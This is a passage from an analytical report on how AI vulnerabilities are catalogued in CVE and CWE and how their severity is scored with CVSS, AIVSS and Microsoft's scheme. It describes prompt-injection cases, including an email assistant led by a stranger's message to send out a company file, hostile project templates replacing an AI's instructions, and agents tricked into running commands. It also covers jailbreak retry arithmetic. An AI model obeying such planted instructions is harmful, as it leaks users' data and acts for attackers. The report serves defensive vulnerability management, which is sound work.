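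A total in the thousands almost certainly includes many flaws like those in TensorFlow. CWE notes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses common to most kinds of software. Fluency criticises an even looser approach by Wallarm, a company that sells protection for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Wallarm reported over 400 AI-related vulnerabilities for 2024, but according to Fluency, it included almost any flaw near an API, whether or not a model was involved.

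Trend Micro, Fluency and Wallarm all sell security products, and a frightening total can help sell them. A low figure like Fluency's can also win customers, by making the company look more measured than its competitors.

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), a study for an academic workshop on AI and security, took a more systematic approach. A group of AI agents, some proposing labels and others criticising them, sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" and "Adversarial AI". Separating the last two is an improvement because a corrupted software package and an adversarial example need different responses. The totals still depend on how the agents interpreted short and often vague descriptions.

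Even a perfect classifier could count only the flaws that CNAs chose to give CVE numbers. Its total would include Millie's jailbreak but normally omit a jailbreak of ChatGPT, however harmful.

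## Can existing catalogues describe what went wrong inside a model?

A CVE number identifies a flaw, and the CWE entry in its record is supposed to name the mistake that caused it, as CWE-89 does for Django's bug. An entry for a misbehaving model would also need to name a mistake to be useful, but people who write about AI flaws more often describe what the attacker did.

### Attack, weakness and harm

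An attack is what someone does, a weakness is why it works, and a harm is what results. Wiley attacked by typing a fragment of SQL into a search box. The weakness was that the site pasted his text into a command, and the harm was that he saw other people's belongings. The three don't correspond one to one. The same weakness would also have let him empty the table, and he might have got the same data by guessing an administrator's password. A developer can repair only the weakness, so CWE tries to catalogue weaknesses.

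The usual AI terms mostly describe attacks or results rather than what a developer did wrong. "Prompt injection" is an attack, "hallucination" is a result, and "jailbreak" is an attack that people recognise by its result. Recording "prompt injection" as the cause of a leak therefore identifies the attack but not the flaw that allowed it.

Pispa and Halunen, in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, reviewed the available frameworks in 2024 and found only one meant to classify AI vulnerabilities, while several others listed attacks. They point out that one vulnerability can enable several attacks, so a catalogue arranged by attack must list the same flaw in several places, and people looking it up may find different entries.

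### The AI-specific entries in CWE

MITRE, the American non-profit that runs CWE, arranges weaknesses by how abstract they are. A Pillar is a very broad theme, a Class is narrower, a Base is narrower still, and a Variant applies to a particular language or technology. For example, command injection is a Class, and command injection against an operating system is a Base. MITRE prefers people to label real flaws with a Base, because a Base is detailed enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the flaw.

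In April 2026, CWE version 4.20 added a category called "Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology" (CWE-1446). A category only groups entries, so nobody may use its number to label a flaw. CWE-1446 started with four existing entries.

| Entry | Added | What it names | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | March 2018 | A recognition system that doesn't cope with inputs altered to fool it | Class |
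| CWE-1426 | July 2024 | A product that doesn't properly check what a generative model produces | Base |
| CWE-1427 | November 2024 | A prompt built so that the model can't tell outside text from the developer's instructions | Base |
| CWE-1434 | September 2025 | A generative model running with settings that cause too many errors | Base |

MITRE's entry for adversarial examples is CWE-1039, *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*. It sensibly links the danger to classifications that "are used for security-critical decisions", and its one real example is a biometric login. But the name implies that adequate handling exists, and after a decade of work researchers still don't have it for images. The entry has no Base-level entry beneath it to say what the developer should have done. MITRE suggests that this gap may reflect a lack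 of research, and accepts the use of CWE-1039 when nothing better is available. The entry also describes jailbreaks as "better known as prompt injection attacks", which is the confusion Willison complained about.

MITRE's CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, covers what a product does with a model's answer. It gives the example of a front end for ChatGPT that put the model's text into a web page without making it safe, so the text could run as code in a visitor's browser. This is an old mistake with a known fix, and only the source of the text is new. In the April 2025 version, MITRE nevertheless discouraged people from using CWE-1426, because it expected to change the entry and thought people would misread it. A working group had written the entry in two months and chosen to publish quickly. In the same version, MITRE also directed most prompt injections to CWE-77, the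 older entry for command injection, although CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection, had existed since November 2024.

MITRE's page for CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, contains two examples that need very different fixes. In one, a web application takes two CWE numbers from the user and puts them into a prompt that tells a chatbot to explain the difference. An attacker adds a request for a pirate's poem about a parrot. The developer can stop this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. That check is as complete as Django's because legitimate input has a fixed form.

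In the other example, a joke-telling assistant has a secret token in its instructions, and a user asks it to repeat what it knows about the secret. The corrected version tells the model to refuse such requests. MITRE says this reduces the risk significantly, but adds that a developer could leave the secret out of the instructions. That is a much better fix, because the model can't reveal a token it never received.

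An email assistant is harder to protect than either application, because legitimate emails have no fixed form and the assistant has to read them to do its job. Yet the entry rates cleaning user input as highly effective, even though, according to its own description, a model often can't distinguish malicious instructions from others.

### When the weakness is a setting

CWE-1434 is unusual because it covers a failure that may involve no attacker. MITRE's *Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters* uses the example of a coding assistant that invents package names because somebody set its temperature too high. Temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely words when it picks the next one. At temperature T, the program raises each word's probability p to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

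new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all the possible words).

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a real package name and 0.03 to an invented one, treating each name as a single word. At a temperature of 1, the program picks the invented name three times in a hundred. That rises to about nine times in a hundred at 1.5, the bad setting in MITRE's example, and falls to about three times in a hundred million at 0.2, the setting MITRE suggests instead. Here the developer made an identifiable mistake and can correct it by changing the temperature.

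But suppose the model gives the invented name a probability of 60%. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises the chance of picking it to 88%. Temperature controls how strongly the program favours the names the model rates most likely, so it can't correct the model when the most likely name is wrong. Churilov found that five models all invented the same 104 names, which suggests that models give some invented names a high probability.

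MITRE does say that a low temperature won't eliminate invented packages, and that developers can find the best value only by testing. The entry doesn't define an "unacceptably high rate" of errors, so each developer has to choose a threshold. MITRE also says these settings affect a model's learning rate, but that is a training setting and plays no part in running a finished model. When MITRE added the entry, it knew of no clear example among published CVEs.

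### What CWE's editors concede

In a note on the new category, CWE's editors acknowledge that people still find it difficult to tell common AI attacks from the weaknesses they exploit, and that most recent research has focused on attacks or on describing how AI systems are built. According to the note on CWE-1426, the terminology also keeps changing, and there may be too few well-documented real cases to show a pattern.

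The editors also think that mixing instructions and data sets language models apart from ordinary software less than many people who work on AI believe. Their reason is that CWE covers insecure behaviour, whether it comes from the design, the code, the configuration or the training data.

This is a good rule for deciding what belongs in the catalogue, because an assistant that sends a private file to a stranger is behaving insecurely, whatever the reason. But it is a much weaker guide to repair. A programmer can add a missing permission check, but no programmer knows which weights to change if the assistant sent the file because the model followed an instruction in an email. David C's warning about the comparison with SQL injection depends on this difference, and a catalogue that understates it may encourage the mistake he fears.

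MITRE's category *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* is also less distinct than its title suggests. It contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in CWE, but 16 of them are also in a second group, for general weaknesses that frequently appear in products without AI. That group includes three of the four "AI-specific" entries, even the one about model settings, which applies only to products that have a model. CWE-1039 is the only one listed solely as an AI weakness.

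CWE 5.0, released in October 2026, gives the editors better tools for this. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announces a way to mark two entries as overlapping, a field for which aspects of a weakness an entry concerns, and labels for stages in an AI system's development. The release also renames categories "groupings" because people kept confusing categories with Classes.

### One stolen file in four schemes

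Take the email assistant again. A stranger's message tells it to send him a company file, and it does.

The obvious CWE label for prompt injection is CWE-1427. But MITRE warns that an indirect injection may have a different root cause if the product shouldn't have trusted the source of the text. People who classify real flaws haven't settled on one label. Microsoft put EchoLeak under CWE-74, a broad entry for injection of any kind, while GitLab's leak of a private issue was filed under CWE-1427.

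According to a GCVE entry for Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, an attacker could put prompt templates into a software project, and when someone opened the project, Theia replaced the AI's instructions with the attacker's. The entry is labelled CWE-1427, but it is also labelled CWE-829, which covers products that include functionality from untrusted sources. CWE-829 is more useful to a developer because it points to a fix, which is to stop loading instructions from projects the user hasn't approved.

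*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), whose current edition was published in March 2025, sorts attacks on generative models into evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse. Evasion (altering what a model receives in use) and poisoning (tampering with what it learns from) are methods, while privacy and misuse describe what the attacker gains. The theft of a file could therefore count as a privacy attack by its result and as something else by its method. NIST presents the document as a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, not as a list of weaknesses.

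*Prompt Injection*, a page that cross-references the main schemes, lists the NIST entry as NISTAML.018. It pairs that entry with a section of the 2023 edition on *direct* prompt injection, so an indirect injection, such as one in a stranger's email, may need a different entry.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. It groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate goal. For example, prompt injection (AML.T0051) falls under "Execution". This structure suits a team that wants to reconstruct or rehearse an attack step by step. Pispa and Halunen find ATLAS too detailed for classifying vulnerabilities, and note that some of its techniques involve only using a product as intended.

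OWASP's list has the incident under its top entry, LLM01, also called prompt injection.

| Scheme | Entry for the stolen file | What it records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | CWE-1427 | A fault in how the product builds its prompt | The attacker's route and what he took |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Prompt injection, possibly under another entry for indirect attacks | The attacker's method | The mistake in the product |
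| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051 | One step in the attacker's plan | The mistake in the product |
| OWASP | LLM01 | A risk that developers should plan for | Whether the attacker was an outsider or the user |

A defender would want to know that the assistant could open files the stranger could not, and that it could send them outside the company, but all four entries leave this out. Developers can change both capabilities, and Microsoft's repairs to EchoLeak worked partly by blocking the route data took out of the company.

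CWE can record the first of these facts if the analyst thinks to look for it. CWE-250, one of the 13 ordinary weaknesses among MITRE's 17, covers software that runs with more privileges than it needs. MITRE lists "Excessive Agency", a term from AI security, as another name for it. A record with both CWE-250 and CWE-1427 would describe the stolen file quite well, and a developer can follow CWE-250's advice to remove the unnecessary privileges.

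None of the entries identifies the model, even though a vulnerability can depend on which model is used. A CVE record published in November 2026 describes one such vulnerability in Kiro Web, Amazon's online programming tool. According to the copy in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, an attacker could run commands in a customer's workspace by getting the AI agent to repeat hostile text. The attack worked in combination with certain models, and the description names five examples, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. But the field for affected products lists only Kiro Web and a range of dates, so a scanning tool that checks that field would not find the model names.

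### Does AI need a catalogue of its own?

Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring gave one answer in an August 2023 article for CISA, "Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception". Spring, the lead author of the 2020 study of CVE numbers for algorithms, returned to the theme in April 2026 with a talk called "AI Systems Are Software Systems" at VulnCon, a conference on vulnerability management. CWE's editors cite both the article and the talk in the note on their new category.

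On this view, the outcome of an attack matters more than its mechanism. A company that has lost a file has to find out what was taken, close the route and warn the people affected, whether the cause was a missing check or a model that was tricked. Defenders who know how to limit privileges and isolate untrusted code can already use those skills on AI products. The 13 ordinary weaknesses support this view, as does the Amazon tool bug that let an attacker skip a consent request.

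The argument is less helpful when security teams don't handle the outcome. If a model ranks women below men, the outcome is serious, but CWE has no category for it. The argument is also less helpful for adversarial examples, because the mechanism determines which defences could work.

Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, propose parallel catalogues for AI. These are a weakness list, AI-CWE, and a database, AIVD, which would work like NVD and give each flaw an "AI-CVE" number. Every record would have 15 fields, including the model, weakness, root cause, impact and mitigation. Each model would also come with a list of its components, such as its training data, architecture and software dependencies.

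They argue that CWE can't capture weaknesses that come from data and learning, and that nothing equivalent exists for AI. The second claim was too strong even in 2024, since CWE-1039 was already six years old, though CWE had very little else on AI.

Their AI-CWE starts with four classes of weakness:

- checks that let malicious samples into the system
- data handling that doesn't filter out noise and small alterations
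- learning algorithms that crafted inputs can mislead
- missing or poor privacy safeguards

These classes have the same problem as CWE-1039. The description "the algorithm is open to crafted inputs" mostly restates that the attack works. The classes also overlap, so the stolen file could go under the first, second or fourth.

The 15 fields are the better part of the proposal. Fazelnia and colleagues fill them in for membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. The attacker trains imitation models, learns how their outputs differ between records that were and weren't in their training data, and then looks for the same difference in the target's outputs. The sample record covers the attack in the description field, lists the loss of privacy under impact, and gives the root cause as the service revealing its full list of probabilities.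 This is a weakness that a developer can address by returning only the most likely answers or by rounding the figures.

The sample also shows how hard such records are to fill in. It lists Google's and Amazon's cloud services as the affected products, Facebook as the model's creator, and "2017" as the version. A customer of either service would struggle to tell whether the record applied to them.

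The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is already a separate catalogue, though a small one. In 2024, Pispa and Halunen thought it too narrow because it covered only flaws that arise while developers are building a model, not ones that appear after release. They also found some categories too broad, such as environmental safety, and others hard to understand as vulnerabilities, such as the lack of a global explanation for a model's decisions. That lack may be a good reason not to buy a model, but it is hard to say how an attacker would exploit it.

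Their own scheme classifies a flaw by the stage at which it arises (development, training or deployment), the quality it damages (such as accuracy, fairness, privacy or safety), and how far the system ends up from what its creator intended. This last measure is a seven-step scale, from a system that works correctly to one that carries out an attacker's wishes beyond its intended limits. The stolen file would be a deployment flaw that damages privacy, near the top of the scale. The hiring model would be a training flaw that damages fairness, which is more than CWE can record about it. But the scheme doesn't identify a flaw's cause, so a developer would still have to look elsewhere for it.

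Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) falls between the two camps. The company, which sells security products, wants a catalogue of AI risks, but built into trusted frameworks such as CVE. It cites the White House's AI Action Plan, which recommends sharing information about AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. It also objects that CVE leaves out harmful objects such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. That gap is smaller than the company suggests, at least under the rules that took effect in August 2026, because a tampered copy of a respected model can qualify for a CVE number.

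### The price of a second record

A second catalogue needs people to maintain it, and the NVD shows how easily that work can fall behind. The contract for adding details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to its records lapsed in February 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the backlog was about 13,000 records that June and had passed 27,000 by the end of 2025. NIST had no strategic plan for the database.

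The same evaluation describes a case in which two bodies analysed the same flaws. CISA began enriching records in May 2024 and did nearly all the same work as NIST. NIST could have used the results to cut its backlog, but its system could not show who had supplied which detail. CISA's work would have appeared under NIST's name, so NIST was unwilling to use it until the system and its procedures had changed in March 2025. The inspectors estimated the waste at only about $200,000, but the delay was probably worse. These problems arose between two agencies of one government that used the same public information and the same CVE numbers. A separate AI database with its own numbers would also need someone to match its entries to CVEs.

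In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability record. It had enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025, more than ever before, but submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year earlier. It now gives priority to certain records, such as those for flaws that attackers are known to be using. The others still appear in the database, but are marked "lowest priority", and most of the old backlog has moved to a group called "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record. Few prompt injections are recorded as having been exploited, so many AI records may now carry only the details that the vendor or CISA provided.

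Keeping everything in one place also has a drawback if the entries don't give defenders useful information. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 32 CVE records under CWE-1427. One is for IBM's operating system for business servers, which could run a user's code with an administrator's powers because of the way it looked up a software library. The description doesn't mention a language model. Somebody probably meant to enter CWE-427, which covers unsafe search paths, and typed an extra digit. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* shows what looks like the same mistake in a record for building-control software. A count of AI vulnerabilities based on CWE-1427 would include both records.

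Even a correct label may not help much. MITRE's D3FEND catalogue is meant to connect weaknesses with defences, but its page for CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, links to no defensive technique. An administrator who follows the label from a CVE record to CWE-1427 and then to D3FEND learns only that the product has a prompt injection problem, which was probably already clear from the record's title.

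A separate database wouldn't solve this, because its editors wouldn't know the causes either. Adding fields to existing CVE records would help sooner and wouldn't require a new set of identifiers. With a field for the model, people could find Kiro's five records by searching for the model involved. If analysts also recorded the excessive privileges alongside the injection, developers would have something to fix.

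A separate catalogue makes much more sense for flaws that CVE doesn't accept, such as the biased hiring model. It wouldn't duplicate CVE's records, and investigators need different fields for these flaws, such as the group that the model treats badly and the number of cases tested.

NIST may yet change the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). In August 2026 it asked for advice on modernising the database. One question, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), was whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an "AI-driven environment". Comments closed on 13 October.

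## How can severity be scored when a failure happens only some of the time?

Scoring severity requires knowing what an attack does. One demonstration was enough to show this for Django's bug, but an attack on a chatbot may fail 20 times and then work on the next try. A security team needs to know how often the attack works before judging how serious it is.

### Repeated tries

Suppose an attack works with probability p on each try, and no try affects the next. The chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

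1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 500 tries, the chance is 99.3%. An attack success rate of 1% is little protection when tries are cheap and one success is enough, as for a user who wants poison instructions. It protects better when failures are costly. A vendor may close an account after a run of forbidden requests, and a stranger attacking an email assistant needs a new email for each try. (He could also send one email to 500 employees.)

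The formula is wrong if the tries aren't independent. When a program always picks the most likely word, a prompt that fails once will nearly always fail again. Averages over many prompts can also mislead. If one prompt in 100 always works and the others never do, the average is 1%, but an attacker who knows the right prompt succeeds every time.

The same arithmetic applies when vendors check a report. For the chatbot that begins a helpful answer to a dangerous request in 3% of runs, a vendor who runs the prompt ten times has a 74% chance of seeing only refusals, and would need 99 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. This matters because some vendors reject reports that they can't reproduce.

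A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the attack's success rate is zero. After n failed attempts, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p. So 300 failed attempts rule out only rates above about 1%, and a rate just below that could still be high enough for an attacker who can try many times. The same limit applies when testing whether a fix worked.

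*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested 94 prompts on each of ten small language models, and six of the models resisted all of them. But by the rule of three, zero failures in 94 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/94, or 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The 3% limit also holds only for prompts like the 94, which came from Reddit, GitHub, public datasets and research papers. It doesn't cover attacks that someone later designs for one of these models.

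### What a report should contain

Cattell and colleagues argue that a report about a model has to meet a standard of statistical validity. To let someone else check the result, the report should contain:

- the exact model version and the date of the test
- the settings, including the temperature, the developer's instructions, and any tools or filters
- the prompts, the number of trials, and whether each trial began a new conversation
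- the number of successes, with an interval for the true rate
- the rule for deciding what counted as a success, and the outputs themselves

The confidence interval matters most in small tests. Three successes in 100 trials give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 8.5% for the success rate. Across that range, an attacker with 50 tries has a 39% to 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The other details matter because they change the result. *SoK* found that measured harmfulness depends on the model, the attacker's access, the configuration of attacks and defences, the sample of prompts and the judge. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) lists "model ambiguity" and "prompt sensitivity" among the pitfalls of security research on language models. If a report names only "ChatGPT", the reader can't tell which model was running or how it was set up.

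Sometimes the reporter can't determine how often a failure happens, because a company that hosts a model can change it without notice. Cattell and colleagues point out that users often can't see which version they are using. Once the company has fixed the problem, nobody outside can reproduce it, so the dated outputs may be the only evidence left.

Judging success can be the hardest part. If two judges disagree about whether an answer is harmful, they will also disagree about the success rate. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

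kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two judges each labeled 90% of answers harmless at random, they would agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 85% of the time, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.17. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) adds that Cohen's kappa requires the same two judges to rate every answer, while tests of AI agents often use a changing group of people or models. Readers therefore need to know who judged which answers, even when kappa is high.

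The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires "reproducible evidence" and a check by a person, but does not specify a number of trials. It covers flaws that AI companies find in products, and one working demonstration of such a flaw is often enough.

### Recomputing a real CVSS score

CVE-2024-3303 is the GitLab flaw that exposed a private issue through prompt injection. GitLab scored it 6.4, or "medium", under CVSS 3.1. The CVE record, filed under MITRE's CWE-1427, lists the eight ratings behind the score.

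Seven of the ratings have a fixed weight here, and the eighth, scope, determines which version of the formula applies.

| Rating | GitLab's choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attacker can be) | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | High | 0.44 |
| Privileges required | Low | 0.62 |
| User interaction | Required | 0.62 |
| Scope (whether the effects reach beyond the vulnerable component) | Unchanged | – |
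| Confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | High | 0.56 |
| Availability | None | 0 |

So the attacker needs an ordinary account, and somebody else has to do something for the attack to work. With unchanged scope, the calculation has two parts:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0)] = 5.18

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 1.18

The impact and exploitability subscores add up to 6.36, which CVSS rounds up to 6.4. If GitLab had rated the attack complexity low, its weight would have been 0.77 instead of 0.44. That would have raised exploitability to 2.07 and the overall score to 7.3, or "high".

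Either choice could be reasonable for an attack that works only sometimes. Attack complexity concerns conditions outside the attacker's control, and a model's random choice of words is arguably one of them. But an attacker who can easily retry doesn't need to control it. GitLab doesn't explain its choice in the record.

The integrity rating affects the score even more. GitLab rated the effect on integrity as high, although the description mentions only the theft of an issue's contents. With no effect on integrity, the score would be 4.8. Scores for prompt injection can therefore differ for reasons other than uncertainty about success rates.

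### What CVSS has no place for

CVSS has no field for a success rate. Attack complexity is the closest, but it has only two values, so an attack that works half the time and one that works once in 10,000 tries could get the same rating.

CVSS also handles harm to outsiders poorly. It scores a jailbreak that produces poison instructions 0.0, because the jailbreak has no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The biased hiring model would also get 0.0. Version 4.0 has an optional "Safety" field for physical injury and another for whether an attacker can automate the attack, but neither changes the base score. Both fields are undefined in the record for CVE-2025-36730, a prompt injection through a file name in the coding tool Windsurf.

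CVSS also has no field for an agent's authority. "Privileges required" describes the attacker's access, not the agent's. The scorer can account for the agent's access when rating the impact, but the top rating is "high". An assistant that can leak one executive's entire mailbox and one that can leak every mailbox in the company might both be rated "high". *LLM in the Middle* (2025) gives a related example in which an insider threat gets the same severity whether a company runs the model on its own infrastructure or on someone else's.

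Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems*, tested how well CVSS and three other scoring systems distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and poisoning. Three language models rated every attack, and the researchers averaged the ratings and reviewed the models' reasoning. The scores varied little between attacks, so the researchers concluded that many of the existing scoring factors are poorly suited to these attacks.

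That conclusion may be right, but the method could have produced some of the similarity in scores. Averaging three ratings removes some of the variation, and the language models may have given similar ratings to attacks that a human expert would rate differently. The researchers checked their method on nine ordinary CVEs with published scores, all from 2019 or earlier. The models could easily have seen those scores during training.

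### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft rates flaws in its AI systems by what an attacker could achieve and, for some attacks, by how confidential the information is. It does not use a formula.

| Attack | What the rating depends on | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or adversarial example that takes another user's data or acts with that user's privileges | Whether a user has to do anything | Critical if not, Important if so |
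| Poisoning a model or its training data | Whether the model's output affects other users or only the attacker | Critical or Low |
| Copying a model by studying its answers | How confidential the model is | Critical, Important or Low |
| Reconstructing records from the training data | How confidential the data is | Important, Moderate or Low |
| Working out whether a record was in the training data | How confidential the data is | Moderate or Low |

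The GitLab flaw would probably be "Important" on this scale, because it needed some user interaction. Harmful content stays outside the ratings.

Success rate plays only a small role in Microsoft's severity scoring. Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is, but gives no scale. For attacks that infer private information, it requires the attacker to reach a "sufficient" level of confidence or accuracy, but gives no figure. That condition is sensible, because a method that guesses correctly 51% of the time whether a patient's record was in the training data reveals almost nothing about any one patient. Microsoft sets no equivalent condition for prompt injection, and perhaps doesn't need to, since a single success can expose a whole file.

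### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS score and raises it according to what an agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version on 19 March. Its formula is

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M.

CVSS here is the version 4.0 base score. F is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors are autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and self-modification. T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation.

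In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually change the goal of a long-running assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1. The assistant gets 0.5 for autonomy and 1 each for language, context, unpredictability, opacity, memory and self-modification, so F is 6.5. A demonstration exists and there is no mitigation:

[2.1 + (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97] × 1 = 7.08

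This rounds to 7.1, so a "low" flaw becomes a "high" one. When the increase is this large, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by limiting its memory or tools, because patching the original flaw won't help much. That is good advice for prompt injection, which often has no patch.

However, the formula could give a more reliable attack a lower score than a less reliable one. OWASP gave this attack a high CVSS complexity rating partly because it takes trial and error, which lowers the starting score. It then gave the assistant a full point for unpredictability, which raises the final score. If the assistant behaved the same way every time and nothing else changed, the final score would drop to 6.3, or "medium". The formula still has no input for a measured success rate such as 3 in 100.

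The formula also narrows the range of scores. For this assistant, with the same T and M, it simplifies to about 6.3 + 0.37 × CVSS. Taken literally, it gives a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 a score of 6.3 and puts every other flaw between 6.3 and 10. OWASP's ten examples span all four CVSS bands from low to critical, but their AIVSS scores are all high or critical. OWASP chose serious scenarios and assumed no mitigation, so other assessors may see a wider spread.

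Mitigation can lower the score substantially. In another example, an attacker gets an agent to infect a company's internal systems, and the score is 9.9. Strong mitigation would reduce that to 6.6, below the original CVSS score of 9.4, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor.

An earlier design, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, multiplied nine AI-specific ratings between 0 and 1. A system rated 0.5 on all nine would get about 0.002 for that part of its score, before an adjustment for the model's complexity. The current version avoids this problem by adding its ten factors. But the earlier design also rated discrimination and harm to society, which the current factors don't cover.

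### Do people give the same flaw the same score?

Scorers disagree about ordinary software too. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) mentions a flaw, CVE-2023-29578, that NVD scored at 8.8 and another database at 5.5. A scoring system for AI doesn't need perfect agreement among scorers to be as good as existing ones.

A recent study found encouraging agreement among raters using AIVSS. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents pay for things on a user's behalf. It lists 48 threats and scores them with AIVSS, and only eight reached the "high" band in any of the system designs considered. Eight independent raters then assigned severity bands. Pairs of raters chose the same band 92.3% of the time (interval 84.6% to 98.0%), and 111 of 120 ratings matched the reference band.

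This is good evidence that trained people can apply the system consistently to one well-described protocol, but weaker evidence that they can tell serious threats from minor ones. Exact agreement isn't corrected for chance, so it will be high if most threats belong in the same band. Agreement also doesn't show that higher-scoring threats cause more damage, so the raters could all be wrong.

Assessors may find it harder to agree about mitigation. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating for 60% of the controls and were within one level for 96.7%. Many disagreements were about controls that were documented but not clearly enforced. The study covered controls rather than flaws, but AIVSS needs a similar judgement for M. In the example of the manipulated assistant,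 changing M from "no mitigation" to "partial mitigation" lowers the score from 7.1 to 5.9, moving it from high to medium.

Using language models to score severity hasn't solved the problem. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 vulnerability reports for which vendors and researchers had already agreed CVSS ratings. With the best prompting method, the models chose the right severity band for 49.6% of reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". With every prompting method, they overestimated the severity of at least 45% of reports. When the prompt included an example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 "low" flaws. The models were from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

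Feng and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the bias toward overrating minor attacks. One believable route to serious harm is enough for a high score, but a low score requires evidence that no worse route exists, which reports rarely provide. The clean tests of the six small models have a similar limit, since 94 failed attacks can't show that no attack works. The bias is another reason for caution about Mansour Bahar and Wazan's results. If their language models also tended to overrate minor attacks, the scores would look more alike than they should.

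The same bias could affect *SkillVetBench* (2026), which used a language model to judge add-ons for AI agents. Add-ons that exposed data averaged only 1.84 on CVSS 4.0, but the model labelled them suspicious. *SkillVetBench* interprets this as a sign that CVSS misses danger in an add-on's written instructions. That may be right, but the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the CVSS score or the model's label was wrong.

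### Precision without evidence

A new formula can make scores look more precise without making them more accurate. AIVSS gives results to one decimal place, but its designers chose the weights by judgement. OWASP calls its value of 0.67 for strong mitigation a "provisional anchor" and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their mitigations work. The formula also gives equal weight to factors that seem very different, such as taking instructions in natural language and having powerful tools.

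OWASP partly answers this objection. It tells users to treat scores of 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent and never to average scores, because a one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. But the severity bands depend on the same weights as the scores, and one disputed factor can move a flaw from medium to high.

A better defence is that the ten ratings are useful even if the final number isn't. A developer who learns that an assistant has long-term memory and acts without approval knows what to restrict, but couldn't learn this from a CVSS score of 2.1. This is a reason to publish the ratings, even if nobody adds them up.

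Adding another severity score may also add to the confusion. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems for ranking ordinary vulnerabilities and found kappa values close to zero, meaning the systems agreed about as often as chance would predict. They measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong, but a security team with four rankings still has to decide which flaw to fix first.

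One of those systems, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), uses a decision tree instead of a formula. CISA already records answers to three of its questions in many CVE records: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. The automation question is especially relevant when attacks sometimes fail, because an attacker who automates them can make up for a low success rate with many attempts. The CVE Program recommends SSVC alongside CVSS in its pilot, and OWASP is working on a version for agents.

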